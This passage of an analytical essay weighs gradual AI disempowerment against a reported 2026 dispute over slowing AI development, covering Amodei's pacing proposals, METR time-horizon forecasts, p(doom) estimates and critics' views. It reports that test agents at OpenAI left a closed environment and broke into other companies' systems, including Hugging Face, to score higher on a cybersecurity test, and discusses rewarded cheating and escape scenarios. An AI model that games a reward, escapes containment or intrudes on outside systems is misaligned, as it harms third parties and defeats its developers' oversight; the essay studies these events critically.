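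### A theory that is hard to test

Kasirzadeh calls for better monitoring and for computer simulations of how the harms interact, in response to the objection that accumulative risk is too complex to predict. Simulations could show whether her assumptions lead to collapse, but not whether the assumptions are true. She also leaves open how to identify early signs that a society is close to the point of no return.

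The best measurements so far concern individuals. Sharma and colleagues searched Claude conversations for signs of distorted beliefs and judgement, which they call "disempowerment". They found that it became more common as factors such as a user's vulnerability grew more severe. But a user who lets a chatbot decide whether to end a relationship has lost a different kind of control from a citizen whose government no longer needs her. Conversations about software showed very little potential for the individual kind of disempowerment, but a programmer with sound judgement can still use AI to automate a colleague's job. The individual measure could therefore stay low in the occupations where AI first starts to replace workers.

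Researchers could test parts of that chain. If it is right, governments that come to depend less on wage taxes should become less responsive to what ordinary voters want, other things being equal. If the share of revenue from wage taxes fell for ten years in several countries and their governments remained just as responsive, the argument would be much weaker. Researchers could also record how often officials overrule an AI system's decisions, although a low rate might mean only that the system is usually right.

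Another problem is that the theory can link almost any social harm to catastrophe. A biased hiring tool might make its victims distrust institutions, their distrust might weaken a democracy, and that democracy might then mishandle a pandemic. Each step is possible, but a similar chain could start with bad roads. Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social risks have existential implications. Without a way to tell which ones do, campaigners could call whatever they already wanted to fund "existential".

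### Which harms move up

A social harm belongs in the argument about gradual disempowerment if it damages people's ability to correct it or other harms. This test also helps with a challenge in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to well-aligned AI. Handing over a decision may improve it, but doing so is much less dangerous if people can take the decision back when they turn out to be wrong about the AI.

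Jedlička uses railways to explain how a choice becomes hard to reverse. Once companies have laid track of a certain width and built trains to fit it, changing the width is expensive even if another would work better. A government that builds its courts, tax offices and police around one company's AI could find it similarly hard to switch, and it might also lose the staff who remember how to do the work.

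| Harm | Could people still correct it later? | Effect on its priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI surveillance and policing | With difficulty, because it can stop critics from organising | moves up |
| Power concentrated in a few AI companies | With difficulty, if the companies influence the rules meant to limit them | moves up |
| AI replacing public officials | Only if someone keeps the skill and authority to take over | moves up if nobody does |
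| Job loss | Usually, unless workers as a whole lose their bargaining power | moves up only if it is widespread |
| False information | Usually, while people still share some sources they trust | moves up if those sources disappear |
| A biased hiring tool | Yes, through courts, regulators or a better tool | unchanged |
| Dependence on a chatbot | Usually, because companies can change the product | unchanged |

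"Unchanged" means only that this argument gives no extra reason to prioritise a harm. Discrimination may still deserve priority because it is well documented and falls on people who are already badly off. The experts in the Delphi study gave power centralisation one of their highest severity scores without being asked whether it could become permanent, so its high rank doesn't depend on this argument alone.

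Some harms, such as the spread of a fake sexual image, are irreversible only for their victims. These would rank higher in the table if they also drove enough people out of public life to weaken the institutions that could respond. Someone who thinks harms should be ranked by what happens to each victim can reasonably reject the table.

The argument also doesn't remove the need to choose which risks to work on. Tests for deception won't stop a government from becoming dependent on AI that works as intended, and an AI system could still escape its developers next year despite work to keep officials accountable. Gradual disempowerment is also hard to prevent, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the whole process.

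Smaller parts of gradual disempowerment are easier to work on. For example, a government could require every benefits office to operate for one week a year without its AI system. An office that couldn't manage would find out while it still had experienced staff to train the others.

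## The dispute of autumn 2026 over the pace of AI

Gradual disempowerment would probably take years, so people would have some time to notice it and respond. In 2026 many people who build AI warned that society might not have that time, because AI was starting to speed up its own development. Between July and November, employees of the leading companies asked for a way to slow the work, one researcher resigned in protest, and two companies interrupted or postponed training. Critics replied that talk of extinction was again drawing attention away from harms AI already causes.

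### From the July letter to the November delay

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the alarm to three announcements by AI companies. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June, it called for a global mechanism to pause AI development and said that Claude now wrote more than 80% of its code. In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had left a closed test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

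A week later, employees of several AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might increase capabilities faster than people could learn to understand or control them, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to pace that research. More than 1,200 people signed, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief scientist. Unlike the signatories of the 2023 pause letter, they weren't asking any company to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some doubted that pacing would work. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought it might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to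 a panicked response in a crisis.

The employees turned to the government because their companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies may both prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but they end up racing because each expects to win customers if only the other slows down and to lose them if it slows down alone. The Korea Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Anthropic used similar reasoning in February, when it removed a promise to halt development if it couldn't control the risks. Companies can still pause despite competition, as OpenAI did when it halted training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. But a two-week pause sets a company back much less than the six-month pause that the 2023 letter asked for.

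On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work, agreed and put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10%.

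Both men were warning about future models. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes Hubinger as saying that present models pose a low risk. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors, because it might produce a superintelligence that nobody knew how to align. Coxon told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now", according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

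Four days after the resignation, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build new AI. He also thought agents like those in the Hugging Face incident could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such agents might be able to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

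Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of advanced AI, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with almost the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

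On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to safety and security, while smaller experiments continued. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Google had meanwhile released four frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), as one would expect in a prisoner's dilemma.

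Some of the people most worried about AI thought the companies were still doing too little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes companies can build AI safely. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei never explains why he believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong. Thezvi adds that evaluators haven't received the full access Anthropic and OpenAI promised, because companies also want to protect their trade secrets.

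### The argument from lead time

People who rank the risks of rapid capability gain first don't have to show that AI has already caused a catastrophe, because a slow remedy may have to start before the harm appears. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

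One way to measure this growth is a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, usually sets the rate at 50%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it put the most capable model it had measured at 16 hours or more. Estimates of how long the horizon takes to double range from about seven months, over the whole period since 2019, to about four months for recent models. If the trend continues from 16 hours:

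horizon = 16 × 2^(months from now ÷ months per doubling)

| | Doubles every 4 months | Doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 128 hours | about 52 hours |
| After two years | 1,024 hours | about 172 hours |

After one year, the faster trend reaches tasks that take a person about three working weeks, while the slower trend reaches tasks that take just over one.

Suppose that AI becomes dangerous in some new way when its horizon reaches 512 hours, and that a law against this danger takes two years to pass and enforce. Going from 16 hours to 512 takes five doublings, or 20 months on the faster trend and 35 on the slower one. If legislators start today, they will be four months late on the faster trend and 11 months early on the slower one.

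Now suppose they wait 11 months for better evidence. On the slower trend, the delay does no harm. On the faster one, the law arrives 15 months late instead of four. The effect of a delay is easier to predict when the harm is already happening. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects 1,000 people a year, waiting 11 months means about 900 more wrongful rejections. Someone who isn't sure which trend will hold therefore has a reason to start on the future danger early, even if the hiring tool is doing more harm today.

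But this only determines when to start, not how much to spend. Early work can also achieve little. Amodei thinks this would have been true of a slowdown in 2023.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what a speed limit might do. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model that advances the frontier for research on later models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. If each new model took four months to build, doubled the horizon and then waited 90 days before helping build the next, each doubling would take about seven months. After a year, the horizon would be about 52 hours, compared with a little over 100 with a 14-day wait and 128 with no wait. These figures exaggerate the effect, because people and older models could keep working on the next model during the wait.

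### What the trend figures leave out

METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Every forecast in the table therefore starts at the edge of what METR can measure and extends far beyond it. If the true horizon is already 32 hours, the invented danger level is one doubling closer, leaving four or seven months less to prepare. The curve could also flatten, which METR would have trouble detecting without longer tasks.

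Task length doesn't measure harm either. An AI system that can do three weeks of bookkeeping without help doesn't threaten anyone's life, whereas a chatbot can give a suicidal teenager dangerous advice in a few minutes. The damage an agent can do depends on what it can access, what its users want and which safeguards are switched on. Someone who ranks risks by the trend in time horizons will therefore tend to overlook emotional dependence and discrimination, which don't require long tasks.

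The evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is also mixed. Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's code, but the company has found no sustained doubling of its research speed attributable to AI. Writing code is only part of research. If it took up 40% of a researcher's time and AI reduced that to nothing, the same research would take 60% as long, making the researcher about 1.7 times as fast. People would still have to choose the questions, wait for experiments and decide what the results mean.

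In its August risk assessment, Anthropic reported "early signs of potential acceleration" and said it had become less confident that the risk from automated research was low, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. That is a good reason to watch research speed closely, but Amodei made a stronger claim a few weeks later when he described "drastically faster" progress.

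### What a 10% estimate can tell us

A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Hubinger gave his as a personal view, but publications soon attributed it to others. The summary above The Korea Times' report presents it as Anthropic's estimate, and Arc Digital attributes it to Coxon. The attribution to Anthropic matters because a company's considered assessment would be more significant than one employee's guess.

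Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, who have spent much of their careers criticising predictions of environmental apocalypse, object to p(doom) more generally. They want people to trace the pathways to disaster and examine the assumptions and mathematics behind each number. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes a related complaint the psychologist made that year. He thought people who fear extinction start with a couple of assumptions and then add "one dubious assumption after another".

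An invented example shows why the steps matter. One route to extinction might go like this:

1. Companies automate AI research within ten years.
2. The resulting systems pursue goals that nobody intended.
3. People fail to stop them.
4. The outcome kills everyone, not just some people.

If each step has a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole route has a chance of 0.6⁴, or about 13%. At 40% each, the chance is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. Two people who disagree moderately about each step could therefore differ fivefold in their final answer. Writing out the steps also shows where work might help. If better containment reduced step 3 from 60% to 30%, for example, it would halve the 13%. A government can't learn any of this from a bare "more than 10%". The list covers only one route, though, and adding others could raise the total.

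The Breakthrough Journal writers also think extinction is the wrong standard. They cite a 2025 study in which RAND, an American research organisation, ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people or more, so a government that asked only about extinction would misclassify it. This is a strong point for anyone who doesn't share the longtermists' special concern about extinction.

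The two writers accept that the summer's incidents revealed real faults, but explain them without assuming that any AI system acted of its own volition. In their account, training had rewarded cheating that nobody detected. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a poorly secured environment, with its usual safeguards switched off. The writers compare such tests to test flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits, and say there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

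Their explanation of the causes is convincing, but it conflicts less with the safety researchers' account than they suggest. Many of those researchers fear this same process, in which training rewards behaviour nobody wanted and the system repeats it elsewhere. The comparison with test flights is also imperfect, because the agents broke into the systems of companies that had not agreed to take part.

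The writers call misalignment an incoherent concept because people apply it both to a model that follows instructions to make a bioweapon and to one that breaks instructions by hacking a website. Most safety frameworks avoid this problem by calling the first case misuse. But the writers are right that people haven't agreed on whose intentions an AI system should follow, a problem Leo XIV also raised.

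### Who counts as an expert

An essay in the British magazine Prospect asks why the public should believe Coxon and Hubinger. Warnings like theirs had been familiar since at least 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Yet when a junior researcher repeated them on social media, journalists mostly assumed that people who make the technology must understand its dangers best. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter responded only with shock. The linguist Emily Bender complains that news coverage treats people in the industry as experts and puts critics in a "sceptics box".

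The essay argues that this narrow idea of expertise has shaped the field. Early AI researchers took chess as a test of intelligence, but the computer that beat the world champion in 1997 could only play chess. According to the essay, companies now define AGI by the abilities they can measure and sell, and leave out others such as empathy. It also cites AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures, as evidence that AI's real successes come from systems that do one thing very well.

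The argument about expertise is good, because forecasting extinction takes several kinds of knowledge. An engineer at Anthropic may know better than anyone how well an unreleased model finds security flaws, but building a model doesn't qualify anyone to judge whether a country could keep its hospitals open after a huge cyberattack. That question is for people who run hospitals and power grids. By the same reasoning, a linguist has no special authority on whether an agent can break into a server.

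The point about narrow systems looks much weaker now, because the models that alarmed people in 2026 were general-purpose ones that could also write code and find flaws in software.

Some critics suspect a commercial motive. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, said some of the messaging could be marketing, as both companies were approaching stock market listings. Anthropic's listing in November raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News, so months of talk about extinction didn't frighten investors away, though this doesn't show that the talk attracted them. The suspicion is less plausible for Coxon, who had left the company.

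### Present problems and proven remedies

An essay in *Liberal Currents*, which Arc Digital introduced to its readers, accepts that existential risk deserves some attention. But it argues that fixating on an apocalypse ignores problems with existing AI, and that societies have "proven methods" for dealing with disruptive technology. It says people who oppose those methods can use apocalyptic fantasies as a distraction. The essay also attacks the AI safety movement's culture, comparing the movement's certainty to religious devotion, but an unhealthy culture wouldn't show that the movement is wrong about the risk.

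*Prospect* lists some of the critics' concerns, including job losses, the theft of intellectual property, energy-hungry data centres and the power of a few companies, none of which depends on a superintelligence. In *Salon*, Timnit Gebru names autonomous weapons, damage to the climate and employers who use AI as an excuse to get rid of workers, and says that the "machine-god narrative" exists to distract people from these harms. *Salon* itself ranks climate change above AI as the greatest existential threat, because pollution, heat and floods are already killing people.

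A column in ITWeb, a South African technology publication, describes a remedy that seems to have worked. In 2024 an official American review found that a major breach of cloud email could have been prevented, and criticised the provider's security culture. The provider then promised to put security first even if that delayed new features. The columnist wants the same approach to AI, with independent tests, incident reports and penalties for preventable failures. If an agent misuses a password, investigators should ask who gave it the password and who was supposed to be watching. Talk of an AI system that has "gone rogue" makes those people harder to identify.

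These remedies would have helped with the summer's incidents, whatever one thinks about extinction. They also overlap with the first three of Amodei's five principles for a new law, which are risk assessments, tests and audits, and evaluators inside companies. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors inside banks. The two sides disagree more over the other two, a speed limit on self-improvement and a slower pace for frontier AI as a whole. Ordinary safety rules work less well if a much more capable system fails before anyone has finished investigating the last failure.

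The dispute also covers what the inspectors should look for. UA.News reports that Amodei's tests would focus mainly on biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and national security. An auditor could follow those instructions without checking whether a company's chatbot makes people dependent. ITWeb's columnist thinks workers, affected communities and independent researchers should help set the priorities, so that companies and politicians don't set them alone.

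Federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws, is a more concrete example of how people could lose protection from present harms. thezvi opposes it for frontier AI but sees room for it on deepfakes and child safety, which he treats as ordinary regulatory questions. A law written that way could replace stronger state protections against social and psychological harm. Amodei wants states to be able to go further than federal law in most areas and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, so his version would preserve more of the protection families now rely on in court. Comparing how the two kinds of law would affect existing state rules is one way to test the distraction argument.

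Amodei's speed limit also drew criticism from people who want faster development. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would have the power to stop it. He also thinks large companies would write the rules and use them to keep out competitors. An exemption for small companies might reduce the second danger, but it would not stop officials from misusing their power.

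### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

That autumn the blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker replied with an open letter making four arguments, and Alexander answered with another letter. One of the four arguments is that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that however capable it is, it must still learn about the world through observation and experiment.

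Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, and that later models will be more intelligent still. He mocks the opposing argument by citing a joke paper that claims to prove no machine can be larger than a person, because size has several dimensions. People may disagree about whether a short, fat person is bigger than a tall, thin one, but everybody agrees that a cruise ship is bigger than both. He concedes that models still have uneven abilities, but argues that if they keep improving, they should eventually pass people even at the tasks models do worst.

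He also offers evidence that the abilities go together. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. Psychologists find similar patterns in people and in rats. Their result is good evidence that a model that does well on one test will usually do well on others, but it doesn't prove that a single mechanism is responsible. Newer models have more computing power and data, which could improve many separate skills at once.

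Alexander is more convincing on whether general progress is possible, but his points don't address the need for experiments. Finding out whether a drug is safe over six months may still take six months, even for a very intelligent system. This limit matters most in medicine and other physical sciences, and least in software, where a program can test thousands of ideas in a day with immediate results. Pinker's objection is therefore weakest for cyberattacks and parts of AI research, the areas that worried Amodei most, and stronger against claims that AI could soon do almost anything.

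### Whose expectations the year supported

We can now check some predictions from earlier rounds of this argument. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* describes a 2022 disagreement in which Pinker and the psychologist Gary Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, and Aaronson and Alexander by its abilities. Marcus had noticed that early models couldn't add one trophy to two. Alexander expected larger models to stop making such mistakes, and they did. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially, but time horizons have kept doubling, at least as far as METR can measure them. On this question the people who expected rapid progress were right, and sceptics who still rely on the old blunders should change their minds.

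The Hugging Face incident is harder to interpret. People who worry about misalignment had long predicted that AI systems would find unwanted ways to earn a reward, but anyone who expected companies to supervise powerful software badly could also have predicted a break-in from an insecure test environment. The incident therefore gives little reason to prefer one view over the other. An agent that broke into outside systems despite good containment and normal safeguards would be much stronger evidence for the misalignment view.

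Critics of the industry can also claim to have been partly right. Many of them doubted that voluntary promises would survive competition, and before the summer began, Anthropic dropped its promise to halt development. Its later decision to postpone pretraining is slight evidence against their view, though Amodei himself now wants laws as well as voluntary action.

None of these events showed how likely extinction is. Hubinger and Coxon agree that current models don't pose a risk of extinction, so their forecasts concern systems that nobody has tested. The year's progress also didn't make discrimination or dependence on chatbots less serious, and a critic who had been wrong about every capability forecast since 2019 could still be right that a hiring tool treats women unfairly.

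Amodei has promised to extend Anthropic's delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's safety and security by January. Anthropic's decision will be a small test of whether a company can slow down while Google and others continue to release new models.
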